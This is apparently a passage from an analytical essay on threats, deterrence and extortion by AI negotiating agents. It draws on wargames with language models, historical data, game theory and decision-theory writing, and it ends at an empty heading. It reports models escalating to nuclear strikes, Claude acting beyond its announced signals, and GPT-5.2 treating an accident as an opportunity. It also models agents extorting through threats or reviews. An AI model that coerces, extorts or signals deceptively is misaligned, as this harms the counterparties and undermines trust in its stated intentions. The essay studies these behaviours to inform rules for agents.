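GPT-5.2 often failed to carry out its threats. In one game, after Claude had used a tactical nuclear weapon, GPT-5.2 warned that further advances would bring "appropriate measures", but it only announced that it was considering nuclear weapons. Claude's actions nearly always matched its signals when the stakes were low, but 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones went further than it had announced. In Myerson's terms, opponents had reason to doubt GPT-5.2's resolve and Claude's restraint.

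Threats by GPT-5.2 and Claude were followed by de-escalation at about the same rate, 27% and 29% respectively. Claude's 34 threats are too few to show that a threat gains nothing from a record of following through, because they are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 46%.

Claude's game against itself shows more directly that credible threats are not enough. Each side rated the other as highly credible, yet they were using nuclear weapons by turn 4 and the game was over by turn 7. GPT-5.2 also rated its own copy as highly credible, but its game against itself lasted the full 40 turns without a nuclear strike. Payne concludes that credibility can speed up a conflict as well as prevent one. Myerson's account suggests why. Even if a rival is certain to fight, a player has no reason to hold back if the rival will attack anyway. But these are only two games, and they used different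 scenarios.

Accidents made it harder still to judge a rival's intentions. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of turning into something more violent, and only the side responsible knew that it was an accident. At least one such accident happened in 86% of games. After one of its own, GPT-5.2 wrote that its rival might now see it as willing to escalate unpredictably, and treated this as an opportunity. A rival that expects such harm whatever it does has less reason to show restraint.

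No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took was returning to its starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than surrender, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputations. The game also gave them little reason to concede, because a concession lost territory to a more violent rival without guaranteeing that the rival would stop. Several scenarios also included warnings that backing down would drive away allies or encourage further challenges.

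Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour sharply. It lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of the eight that had one. Payne attributes this to the way a deadline frames the decision. Attacks on the last turn have a simpler explanation, which is that nobody can retaliate once the game is over. GPT-5.2 noted in one game that there was "no future turn to recover". A threat to end a supplier's contract is similarly weak in the contract's last week, when the supplier has little of it left to lose.

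Threats can also fail in ordinary business. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inter-Agent Influence* that when AI agents negotiated over scheduling, coercion gained them little because many negotiations ended without a deal.

### Two kinds of threat in one count

Payne's count does not separate deterrent threats from compellent ones, and the games included both. In one game, Claude warned that any nuclear launch against its territory would bring an overwhelming response. In another, Gemini told its rival to stop all operations immediately or face a nuclear attack on its cities.

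This matters because Payne counts a threat as a failure if the opponent maintains its level of violence. That makes sense for Gemini's demand. But an opponent that heard Claude's warning and kept fighting, but used only conventional weapons, would have done what Claude wanted. The 208 apparent failures may therefore include deterrent threats that succeeded. The 77 apparent successes are uncertain too, because an opponent might have de-escalated for some other reason, such as running short of forces.

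So the 27% shows only that opponents usually did not become less violent right after a threat. It doesn't measure how often deterrence or compellence succeeded, so a developer can't use it to argue that deterrent threats between AI agents are useless, or that they work better than compellent ones. Payne has published his results, so other researchers could sort the 285 threats by demand and check whether the opponent took the forbidden or required action. They would also need to compare turns with threats to similar turns without them.

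After a tactical nuclear strike or worse, the opponent de-escalated in only 4 of 28 cases. Payne, using Schelling's term, concludes that such strikes worked mainly as compellence because they gained territory without making opponents back down. But this is closer to what Schelling calls brute force, because the game's rules transferred the territory whatever the victim chose.

Twenty-one games are also a small sample, and language models don't always answer consistently. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 nuclear scenarios, with many variations, and asked each model every question five times. In the scenarios about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of questions. The models also differed in how often they chose a nuclear threat or strike, from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE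 to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Some of Payne's games might well have gone differently if he had run his tournament again.

Since Payne published his study in February 2026, newer models have replaced all three that he tested. The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues includes some later models, but it measures only what a model would recommend, not how an opponent would respond. It also doesn't distinguish a nuclear threat meant to prevent an attack from one meant to force a withdrawal. The deterrent half of the rule therefore still lacks a direct test on language models.

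### The record between states

The record of compellent threats in real conflicts is larger. Sechser collected 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which a state explicitly demanded a material change from another state and threatened military force if it refused. The target complied in full in 87 of them, or 41%, compared with Downes's figure of about 35% from five studies. Sechser found that these threats rarely came with an explicit deadline, although Schelling thought that a compellent threat needed one.

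Stronger challengers succeeded less often. Those that spent more on their military than the target succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 60% for those that didn't. Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded against targets without them in only 6 of 33 cases. Sechser suggests that giving in to a powerful state is especially bad for the target's reputation, which gives the target more reason to resist. This fits Myerson's view that strong states find it harder to promise restraint.

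But Sechser's figures are simple comparisons, and strong states may also make larger demands. *Compelling with the Bomb?* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) offers another explanation. Target states can usually see how strong a challenger is before a crisis becomes serious. Those that care little about the issue give in early, so the ones still resisting when the challenger makes an explicit threat are unusually determined. If so, the success rate of explicit threats is a poor measure of how much a state's strength influences others.

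The evidence on resolve is also mixed. In Sechser's data, threats succeeded half the time when the challenger also moved troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres, and an eighth of the time when it did not. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a study of compellent threats by American presidents since 1970, challenges the standard theory that such costly signals make threats more effective.

Other critics have questioned what the data measure. *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* points out that the most widely used collections of international crises contain few successful threats by democracies, and few threats of any kind. They also don't properly record whether threats worked, since a state can win a crisis without making the other side comply. Downes and Glaser make a similar criticism of research on nuclear weapons, which often counts every crisis involving a nuclear-armed state. They find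 only ten actual nuclear compellent threats since 1945, about 30% of which succeeded.

| Study | Threats counted | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | 285 conditional threats by language models, of both kinds | The opponent becomes less violent on the next turn | 27% |
| Sechser | 210 compellent threats between states | The target fully complies | 41% |
| Downes and Glaser | 10 nuclear compellent threats | The target gives way, at least in part | About 30% |

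These percentages do not fairly compare AI models with governments. Payne's measure covers a single turn, while a government may take weeks to decide. Governments could also settle a dispute before anyone made a threat, whereas Payne's models began every game in the middle of a crisis.

Sechser counts a threat as compellent only if it demands a change in the material situation at the time. In 1996 Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a disputed island and warning each other to give up their claims. Sechser leaves these threats out because each side had already taken what it wanted and needed the other only to do nothing. By the same definition, an agent that seized a supplier's files and then threatened to retaliate if the supplier tried to get them back would be making a deterrent threat. Sechser says his definition makes no judgement about rightful ownership, so it can't replace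 the rule's question about entitlement.

### Counting attacks that never happen

Researchers have found it much harder to count how often deterrence works, because they disagree about which threats were deterrent. Downes and Glaser say that empirical studies have found compellence harder than deterrence, and they cite a 1984 study by Paul Huth and Bruce Russett. But Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein later argued that many of the cases in Huth and Russett's data could just as well be compellence. For example, the United States saw its threats against China in the 1950s as protecting Taiwan, while China saw them as an attempt to force it to accept the division of its country.

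It is also hard to know why an attack never came, especially if nobody made an explicit threat. Sechser notes that a threat such as "do not invade or I will attack you" can work without anyone saying it.

Imagine 100 pairs of neighbouring states. In 60 of them, the stronger state does not want to attack. In 30, it wants to attack, but the weaker state's army deters it without anyone making a threat. In the last ten, the stronger state prepares to attack, the weaker state threatens to retaliate, and the stronger state calls off the attack in four cases. A researcher who counts only explicit threats finds a success rate of 40%. But 40 states wanted to attack, and deterrence stopped 34 of them, or 85%. If those 30 stronger states had never wanted to attack, the researcher would see the same record, but deterrence would have stopped only four of ten.

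Developers, unlike historians, can avoid this problem by giving a simulated supplier the chance to copy a list in 200 runs, with the firm's agent making a threat in only 100 of them. If the supplier copies the list in 40 runs without the threat and 10 runs with it, the threat probably prevented about 30 thefts. Developers could then vary how often the agent punishes honest suppliers, to see whether the threat stops working at the point implied by Myerson's condition. The hard part would be finding simulated suppliers that behave like real ones.

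## Can an agent that never threatens be exploited?

A developer could avoid the difficulties of threats by building an agent that never makes any. Whether others could exploit that agent depends on how it responds to bad treatment. An accepter takes whatever others offer. A refuser turns down bad deals but inflicts no further harm. A retaliator turns down bad deals and punishes anyone who harms it, but demands nothing. An extorter uses threats to extract concessions, which the rule forbids.

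### Refusing a bad deal

Suppose an agent and another party have 10 to divide. The other party moves first and can offer either a fair split of 5 each or a greedy one that leaves the agent 2. If the agent rejects the greedy split, both get nothing.

First movers who know that the agent accepts every offer will choose the greedy split, so the agent always gets 2. If they know that it rejects greedy splits, most have a reason to offer the fair one, since 5 is better than nothing. Some may still make the greedy offer because they haven't heard of the policy or because their own software can't change its offer. If u is the share of first movers who do this, an agent that rejects greedy splits gets 5(1 − u) on average, which is more than 2 when u is below 60%.

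The limit depends on how little the greedy split leaves the agent. If it left the agent only 1, refusing would be better than accepting for any u below 80%. If it left the agent 4, refusing would be better only for u below 20%. An agent should therefore be more willing to refuse very bad offers than slightly bad ones, and it could also refuse unfair offers only some of the time. It would do better still by accepting 2 from opponents who really are undeterrable, but then every opponent would have a reason to pretend to be undeterrable.

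Refusal creates a problem for the rule. An agent that refuses gives up 2 and gets nothing, which it might not do if nobody could ever learn of its policy. Announcing the policy could then be a contrived threat by Elhauge's test, which would count as extortion because the agent has no prior claim to 5. A developer who wants an agent that refuses has to exempt ordinary refusals from the ban. White's account of coercion supports this exemption, because people normally need no justification for declining a deal.

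### Theft and retaliation

Refusal protects an agent only against actions that need its consent. Suppose the first mover can also steal from the agent, whether or not they agree on a split. The agent loses 4 from a theft and the thief gains 2. A retaliator refuses greedy splits and answers each theft with a penalty that reduces the thief's payoff by 3 and its own by 1. An extorter does the same, but also threatens the first mover with this penalty unless he hands over 2 of his 5. A first mover who gives in keeps 3, and one who resists keeps 2 after the penalty, so all first movers except the undeterrable ones give in.

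The table shows what each agent earns on average if opponents know how it behaves.

| Agent | No theft possible, 20% undeterrable | Theft possible, 20% undeterrable | Theft possible, 70% undeterrable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepter | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Refuser | 4 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Retaliator | 4 | 3 | −2 |
| Extorter | 5.4 | 4.4 | −2.1 |

When 20% of opponents are undeterrable, willingness to retaliate raises the agent's average from 0 to 3. It adds 4 with each opponent it deters and subtracts 1 with each it doesn't, so it raises the average whenever fewer than 80% of opponents are undeterrable. But when 70% are undeterrable, all four agents do badly, and the best is only 0.5 ahead of the worst. An agent facing such opponents needs protection that doesn't depend on what they choose.

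The extorter does best when most opponents are deterrable, but only because the game forces them to deal with the extorter. In a market, a first mover who can earn 5 elsewhere has little reason to settle for 3. When theft is possible and 20% of opponents are undeterrable, the extorter would earn no more than the retaliator if a quarter of the deterrable opponents took their business elsewhere.

### Punishing when the end is near

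The retaliator's advantage depends on opponents believing that it will give up 1 to punish a theft it can't undo. The economist Reinhard Selten questioned such beliefs in 1978 with his chain-store paradox. A chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces one possible competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter the market. A competitor who stays out earns 1, and the store earns 5 in that town. If the competitor enters, the store can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with nothing.

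In the last town, a price war would only cost the store money, because no competitors remain to deter. The last competitor knows this and enters. A price war in the 19th town therefore can't keep the last competitor out, so the store has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning applies back to the first town. All 20 competitors enter, and the store earns 40.

Yet a store that fought early entrants would probably do better. If its reputation kept competitors out of the first 17 towns and it shared the market in the last three, it would earn 91. Even if ten competitors entered in the first 17 towns and the store fought each with a price war, it would earn 41. Trockel (1986) writes that the debate is about the credibility of threats, because Selten found deterrence plausible but his formal analysis did not support it. Selten concluded that people do not always act on the rational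 solution, even when they understand it.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, replied by adding a little uncertainty about the players' payoffs. Suppose competitors think the store might enjoy price wars. With Selten's payoffs, a competitor stays out if he thinks a price war is more likely than not. In the last town, only a store that enjoys price wars would fight one, so the competitor there stays out only if he thinks there is a more than 50% chance that the store enjoys them.

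One town earlier, a suspicion just above 25% is enough to keep competitors out, because even an ordinary store may now fight to seem aggressive. If the suspicion is exactly 25% and an ordinary store would fight a third of the time, the total chance of a price war is 50%. The suspicion needed halves with each additional town, so with ten towns left, one in a thousand is enough. But the reputation effect can break down if competitors are instead unsure whether the store has committed itself to fighting, and can misread its commitment.

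A reputation for retaliating helps an AI agent most when its series of opponents has no known end. A single contract may end on a fixed date, but the same model may negotiate for thousands of other firms. Its willingness to retaliate in the last week of one contract can then protect its other contracts, as long as opponents can tell which model they face and find out what it did elsewhere.

Reputation can't explain deterrence between opponents who would fight only once. The mathematician John von Neumann argued that the United States should attack the Soviet Union immediately, because striking first was the better choice whatever the other side did. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, thinks von Neumann's conclusion follows if both sides are rational and care only about themselves. Since neither side attacked, he concludes that deterrence relies on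 people who do not entirely fit this description and who expect the same of their adversaries.

### Anger and stated threats

Anger is one reason people punish others even when doing so leaves them worse off and they have nothing to gain later. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, model this anger in a game where two players divide $20. The first player can share, keeping $7 and leaving the second player $13, or grab, keeping $17 and leaving $3. After a grab, the second player can accept the $3 or punish, which leaves both with nothing.

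In the model, a player's frustration is the difference between what he expected and the most he can still get. An angry player values an outcome at his own money minus θ × frustration × the other player's money, where θ measures how prone he is to anger. If the second player expected $13 and a grab leaves him at most $3, his frustration is 10. Accepting would give the other player $17, so it is worth 3 − 170θ to the second player. Punishing is worth 0 to him, so he punishes if θ is above about 0.018. If he had expected only $3, he would feel no frustration and would accept.

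Making a threat can therefore make it credible, even if the players never play again. If the second player says he will punish a grab and thinks the first player believes him, he expects her to share. If she then grabs, he is more frustrated and more willing to punish her than if he had said nothing.

The researchers tested the model on 294 people, who each played 20 rounds with changing partners. The cost of punishing varied from $1 to $5. In half of the sessions, the second player could send the first player a message in his own words. In some rounds, the first player had to choose to grab twice, and any message came after her first grab.

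First players shared in 41% of games without messages and 58% of games with them. Second players punished about 30% of grabs in both cases. Messages raised the two players' combined earnings by $1.05 a game, but senders gained and receivers lost.

| | Sharing after a threat | Sharing after another message | Grabs punished after a threat | Grabs punished after another message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
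| Message before the first choice | 66% | 46% | 43% | 18% |
| Message after a first grab | 55% | 34% | 43% | 23% |

People who had threatened were about twice as likely to punish, though they still let most grabs pass. The senders chose what to write, so the threats may have come from people who already meant to punish. Comparing sessions with and without messages avoids this problem, and actual punishment was no higher with messages. But an earlier draft, *Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2019), reports that messages raised the punishment people planned by about 6 percentage points. Plans may be the better measure, because second players could punish only after a grab, and messages changed who grabbed.

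Whether people carry out their threats also seems to depend on the setting. The earlier draft cites an experiment by Ellingsen and Johannesson in which participants made nine threats. Five of these were tested, and the participants carried out only one.

Making punishment cheaper increased sharing more than allowing messages did. In the version of the game without messages, first players shared 68% of the time when punishing cost $1 but only 8% when it cost $5. Messages raised these rates to 85% and 25%.

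One result suggests that an agent that never threatens may be exploited. In the version with two grabs, first players who received a message without a threat became less inclined to share than they had been before reading it. Dufwenberg and colleagues suggest that these players had expected a threat and saw an opportunity when none came. Where threats are common, opponents may see the same opportunity in an agent that makes none, unless they already know that it refuses bad deals.

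Neither player in the experiment had a prior claim to the $20, and sharing gave the second player between $11 and $15 of it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people used threats only to defend what was theirs. A strict rule would forbid an agent from making many of these threats.

### Very cooperative language models

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) tested how cooperative models fare among hostile opponents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

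The seven tournaments used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash, and one also included Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Most began with 24 players: two copies each of ten fixed strategies and two language models. Over five phases, strategies that scored well in one phase received more copies in the next.

In the harshest tournament, each round had a 75% chance of being the last. GPT-4o mini cooperated 96% of the time and died out by the third phase. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 2% of the time and grew from two players to 16. The other eight survivors all used a fixed strategy that defects first and then repeats its opponent's last move.

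But GPT-4o mini was not an accepter. It defected next in five of the six cases where an opponent exploited it and the match continued. Two of the best-known retaliators died out as well: Tit for Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move, and Grim Trigger, which cooperates until its opponent defects and then always defects. Matches averaged only about 1.3 rounds, so retaliators could seldom retaliate. All three did badly because they cooperated first with opponents they would probably not face again.

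Cooperation worked better in longer matches. When each round had a 10% chance of being the last, the number of GPT-4o mini players rose from two to three, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at two. In the tournament with models from three companies, Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving, cooperating 63% of the time right after an opponent had exploited it, and it went from four players to five. GPT-4o mini, which forgave 47% of the time, fell to three players, and Gemini, which forgave 9% of the time, rose to six. Each tournament ran only once, so such small differences may be due to chance. The players also couldn't send messages, so the tournaments did not test threats.

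Later models vary even more. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude's high rate did not make it easy to exploit. It cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent cooperated but only 4.5% of the time after a defection, which is close to how a refuser behaves.

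The models also differed in the last of ten rounds, when they knew that nobody could retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round but never in the tenth. Refusing future deals cannot protect an agent from an opponent like Gemini 3 Pro in the last round. Affonso tested the most advanced models only once against each opponent in each game, so their exact rates are uncertain.

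Opponents who judge a new model by its predecessor's reputation could badly misjudge how it will treat them. In Affonso's data, cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57% over several generations.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for 1,000-round matches. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.5 Flash. Some simulations began with eight aggressive players out of 12. If all strategies had done equally well, the aggressive ones would have taken over in 67% of these runs, but they took over in 12% to 65%, depending on the model and the prompt.

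The cooperative strategies did well because most of them were not accepters. Under the standard prompt, the cooperative strategies written by Claude cooperated with one another 99% of the time but with aggressive strategies only 30% of the time. Mistakes weakened this defence, and aggressive players took over in 52% to 77% of runs when each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. Cooperative players may have punished one another for accidents, as a firm's agent might punish honest suppliers.

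These simulations had only 12 players. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that Willis and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of agents and used a different selection method, found that newer models made outcomes worse for the group.

### What can replace a threat

An agent that never threatens may still be able to protect itself in other ways, most directly with a better defence. A retaliator loses 5 to each undeterrable opponent, 4 from the theft and 1 from carrying out the penalty. If u is the share of opponents who are undeterrable, a lock that made theft impossible would be better than retaliation if it cost less than 5u per opponent. The lock is therefore worth up to 1 when 20% of opponents are undeterrable and up to 3.5 when 70% are. Such a lock isn't always possible. A firm can protect its customer list by keeping it on its own system, but it has to give a supplier the delivery address.

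Exit means refusing to deal with the thief again. If the thief gains 2 from the theft but loses a later deal worth 5, the theft leaves it worse off on average when the chance of that later deal is above 40%. Exit works well between a firm and a supplier that depend on each other, but poorly if the supplier can easily find another customer. The firm may also be unable to leave if nobody else makes the part it needs.

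Reputation systems extend this to strangers. The thief and the agent may never meet again, but the thief may lose a deal with someone who has read about the theft. This works only if reports are mostly true and the thief cannot return under a new name. The agent could also use reviews to extort, by demanding a discount in exchange for withholding a bad one. A developer could prevent this by having the agent post accurate reviews under fixed rules and never bargain over them.

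A platform that hosts both parties can hold the payment until the goods arrive, refund a victim or suspend a thief's account. It often has more of the evidence than either party. But it may favour its larger customers, and it offers little protection against its own misconduct.

Courts can order compensation even when the parties share no platform. If a court would make the thief repay the 4, theft is unprofitable once thieves expect to lose in court more than half the time. But lawsuits are slow, and a victim may spend more on one than it recovers. A thief who is anonymous or lives in another country may never appear in court.

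These substitutes can work together. A thief who faces a 20% chance of losing a deal worth 5 and a 30% chance of having to repay 4 loses 2.2 on average, which is more than the theft is worth. Neither risk alone would be enough to deter the theft. But platforms and courts protect a peaceful agent partly by making threats of their own. Someone also has to report the theft or sue, so the agent's principal can't be entirely passive.

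The gap is hardest to close when the harm is quick and permanent and the culprit has no future business to lose. For example, a supplier about to go bankrupt might sell the customer list. Retaliation would probably fail too, because such a supplier has little left to take. Retaliation has a clearer advantage when the agent can identify the thief, the thief has something to lose, and the theft is too small to take to court and outside any platform's control.

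### What giving up compellence costs

An agent can give up extortion and keep its other protections. In the game with 20% undeterrable opponents, changing from extorter to retaliator lowers its average payoff by 1.4. It no longer takes 2 from each opponent who gives in, but it also avoids the losses from penalizing those who resist. It can still bargain hard by refusing a greedy split.

A ban on all compellent threats would also forbid more defensible ones, such as threats to recover stolen property. Suppose half of the undeterrable opponents stole only because they hadn't heard of the agent's policy, and would return what they took if the agent demanded it back under threat of the penalty. The agent would recover 4 from each and avoid the loss of 1 from punishing them. These opponents are 10% of the total, so banning such demands would lower the agent's average payoff by 0.5. The rule under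 study bans only threats used to obtain concessions, so it can allow a demand to return stolen property.

Extortion may bring no gain to a developer whose agents often deal with each other. When one agent extracts 2, the other loses 2, so concessions cancel out between agents that are equally often on each side. Penalties, however, are a net loss. If 20% of targets resist and each resulting penalty lowers the two sides' combined payoff by 4, extortion lowers each pair's combined payoff by 0.8 on average.

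## Does deterrence work on agents that refuse to yield to threats?

A threat to retaliate is useless against an opponent who will steal regardless. Some opponents steal regardless because their software can't change plans, but a more capable one might do so because it has worked out that ignoring threats benefits it. Logical decision theory, a family of proposals about rational choice, recommends ignoring some threats. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed one version, functional decision theory.

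Under logical decision theory, an agent should choose the policy that does best given that others can predict it. In the standard example, you can take either the first of two boxes or both. The second box always holds $1,000. A predictor puts $1 million in the first box if it expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to take both. The predictor has already acted by the time you choose, so taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking only the first. But if its predictions are right more than 50.05% of the time, people who take only the first box earn more on average, and logical decision theory recommends doing the same.

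Bob can reason about Alice's button in the same way. If Alice could predict that he would refuse to pay, she would have no reason to threaten him. Bob therefore does better with a policy of refusing, even though paying looks better than refusing once he believes her threat.

Refusing to yield works only if the threatener's behaviour depends on the target's policy. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor filled the opaque box for everyone, logical decision theory would recommend taking both boxes. Similarly, a citizen who refuses to pay tax is unlikely to change the tax laws, because the government can easily punish one person and almost everyone else pays.

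### The same reasoning applies to deterrence

Suppose again that copying the customer list would gain the supplier 5 and cost the firm 20, and that suing would cost the firm another 5. Suppose also that the lawsuit would cost the supplier 9 in damages and legal fees. An ordinary supplier that believes the firm will sue leaves the list alone. A supplier that follows logical decision theory asks what the firm would do if it knew that this supplier ignored such threats. The firm would not sue, because it would lose another 5 without deterring anyone, so the supplier could copy the list and keep its gain.

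This argument applies to both deterrent and compellent threats. The supplier would ignore "Copy the list and we sue" for the same reason that Bob ignores Alice. If an agent is allowed to deter but not compel, its deterrent threats could therefore fail against the most sophisticated opponents.

The supplier still has to consider firms that would sue anyway, perhaps out of anger. If w is the share of such firms, ignoring the threat earns the supplier 5 − 9w on average, so it should heed the threat if w is above about 56%.

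Having other suppliers to deter can also protect the firm. If the firm deals with 20 suppliers and most of them respond to threats, suing one copier may discourage the rest. The lawsuit costs the firm 5 and each theft it prevents saves 20, so suing pays if it prevents more than a quarter of a theft on average. The firm would then sue even a supplier it knew would ignore threats, and that supplier should therefore not copy the list. This protection disappears if all 20 suppliers ignore threats, because suing one would not deter the others.

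### How dath ilan enforces its laws

*Planecrash*, a long serial novel Yudkowsky wrote with a co-author, describes a society of people who reason this way. One of the novel's main characters comes from that society, dath ilan, an invented version of Earth. The reference page *dath ilan* describes a civilisation of a billion people with one world government, called Governance, and an average IQ equivalent to 143 on Earth.

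Governance threatens only penalties that it would still have reason to impose after someone broke the law. Exiling a murderer meets this condition because it protects everyone else even if it deters nobody. Another country in the novel crucifies people who don't pay their taxes, which fails the condition because the state gains nothing if the crucifixions persuade nobody to pay. The condition closely resembles Elhauge's test for contrived threats, but Yudkowsky gives a different reason for it. Elhauge wants to protect people from coercion, while the founders of dath ilan thought it dangerous to build a society whose laws would stop working if its citizens became more rational.

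Exile still deters someone who would hate to leave from killing. Logical decision theory gives him no reason to ignore the penalty, because Governance would exile him for killing whatever his policy on threats was. So deterrence works on people who refuse to yield to threats, as long as the penalty has some use besides deterrence.

That is easier to arrange for murder than for minor offences. One reader of the novel points to a later passage about a man whose shirt has been stolen and who would have to spend more than it is worth to find the thief. The passage apparently recommends the hunt, because it is better for the first victim to act than the tenth. If catching the thief stops him from robbing nine more people, the hunt is worthwhile for society even if it frightens nobody. But the first victim bears the whole cost while the other nine get most of the benefit, so he needs either public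 spirit or a way to share the cost.

It is less clear how far real governments differ from Governance. Many legal philosophers consider it obvious that the law threatens citizens with punishment. Miotto's *Don't Feel Threatened by Law* argues instead that legal systems rarely address citizens through conditional threats. Even if this is right, a rational offender will care less about how the law addresses him than about whether the state would punish someone it could not have deterred.

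### What Yudkowsky means by a threat

Readers disagree about what counts as a threat in Yudkowsky's fiction. On the narrowest reading, a threat is something you would do only because you expected the other person to respond to it. Bandits who ask a farmer for half his wheat are then not threatening him if they would otherwise kill him and take all of it, so a farmer from dath ilan would hand over the half. One reader objects that this gives bandits who would never kill anyone good reason to pretend to be murderers. The farmer has to judge which kind he is facing, which is much harder than following a rule never to give in.

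On another reading, a threat means doing something because it lowers someone's utility (a measure of how well an outcome satisfies their preferences). If a civilisation builds an interstellar highway through your planet because that is the shortest route, it has not threatened you, however much you mind, but it has if it chose the route because you would mind. By this standard, closing a careless supplier's access to customer data is not a threat, but suing at a loss is, because the firm sues only to hurt the supplier. This reading agrees with Elhauge's test in both supplier cases, but the two can differ when someone acts out of spite, since a spiteful person harms others on purpose and would do it even if he could never announce it.

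A third reader thinks it depends on whether the parties' values are compatible. Parties who can both gain from cooperating should not threaten each other, while parties with nothing to offer each other may use any means to stop each other, provided this leaves them no worse off than letting the other succeed. This fits several scenes in Yudkowsky's fiction in which characters forcibly stop an enemy. As a rule for commercial agents, it would be too strict in some cases, because the firm and its supplier gain from trading and so the firm could never threaten to sue over the list. It would be too loose in others, because an agent that decided it had nothing in common with a competitor could justify nearly any attack on it.

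### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

Always refusing unfair treatment can leave an agent worse off. In the split game with a greedy first mover, an agent that rejected every greedy split got nothing from opponents who could not be deterred. Yudkowsky proposes a rule with smaller losses. *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates it for the same game, with $10 to divide and any split allowed.

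If the proposer keeps 6 and offers 4, the responder should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5, so he would have done better to offer an even split. The responder still gets 4 most of the time. If the proposer keeps any amount k above 5, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/k. Yudkowsky adds that the margin should grow as the offer gets worse, so that the proposer always loses by asking for more.

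| Proposer keeps | Responder is offered | Responder accepts just under | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Always accepts | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 83% | 3.33 |
| 7 | 3 | 71% | 2.14 |
| 8 | 2 | 63% | 1.25 |
| 9 | 1 | 56% | 0.56 |

With the greedy split of 8 and 2, an agent following the rule gets about 1.25 from each undeterrable opponent, while an agent that always refuses gets nothing. If 20% of opponents are undeterrable, the rule raises the agent's average from 4 to 4.25. Always refusing beats always accepting only if fewer than 60% of opponents are undeterrable, whereas the rule beats always accepting as long as fewer than 80% are.

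Other acceptance rules also make the even split the proposer's best choice. For example, the responder could have a 40% chance of accepting an offer of $4, a 30% chance of accepting $3, and so on. But that rule rejects an offer of $4 more than three times as often as Yudkowsky's rule, and each rejection wastes the whole $10.

The rule assumes that the proposer can make only one offer. If he can make another after a rejection, he might first propose to keep 9, then offer an even split if that fails. He would average about 7.2 and the responder about 2.8. The responder could refuse to consider a second offer, but it would then lose good deals when the proposer had an honest reason to come back, such as learning that his other options were worse than he thought. One suggested remedy is to reject the opening offer, explain the rule, and apply it only to an offer that is clearly final.

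The other side also has to trust that the random choice is made honestly. *Probabilistic Negotiation* gives a first-hand account of an employee who told his boss before a performance review how likely he was to stay after each result: 100% after the top rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% if the company put him on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss did not see the roll, though the employee had offered a way to fix the random number in advance to prevent cheating. An AI agent would need a similar safeguard, because a single refusal looks the same whether the agent is following its rule or being greedy. One reader warned that the same announcement could permanently damage trust in a workplace less used to calculating risks.

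### Swerving 97% of the time

Mikhail Samin's essay on giving in to threats without incentivising them extends the rule to threats in general. His example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, neither gains anything, and if neither does, each loses 100. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver (5 − 1)/2 = 2 on average, which Samin treats as the fair result.

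Now suppose the other driver commits himself to going straight. If you swerve 97% of the time, he expects

0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85,

which is less than the 2 he could have had by agreeing to the coin. You expect to lose 3.97, much less than the 100 you would lose by never swerving.

The difference matters because some drivers will commit to going straight whatever you do. Suppose everyone else agrees to the coin if you refuse to be bullied, and a driver who always swerves gets −1 every time. Never swerving is then better than always swerving only if fewer than about 3% of opponents are undeterrable. With Samin's policy, the limit is about 50%. Even a 3% chance of a crash would be unacceptable if people were in the cars.

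To set the probability, you need to know what the other driver would gain. If he would really gain 20 from your swerving, the coin would be worth 9.5 to him, but committing himself against your 97% policy would be worth 16.4. So threateners have a reason to understate how much they want something. Samin advises someone who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs not to give in at all. One reader objected that you would swerve if a boulder rolled towards your car, although you know nothing of its payoffs either. Samin replied that you should swerve for a natural boulder, because it isn't trying to influence you, but not for one that somebody sent because he expected you to get out of the way.

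### Is the policy itself a threat?

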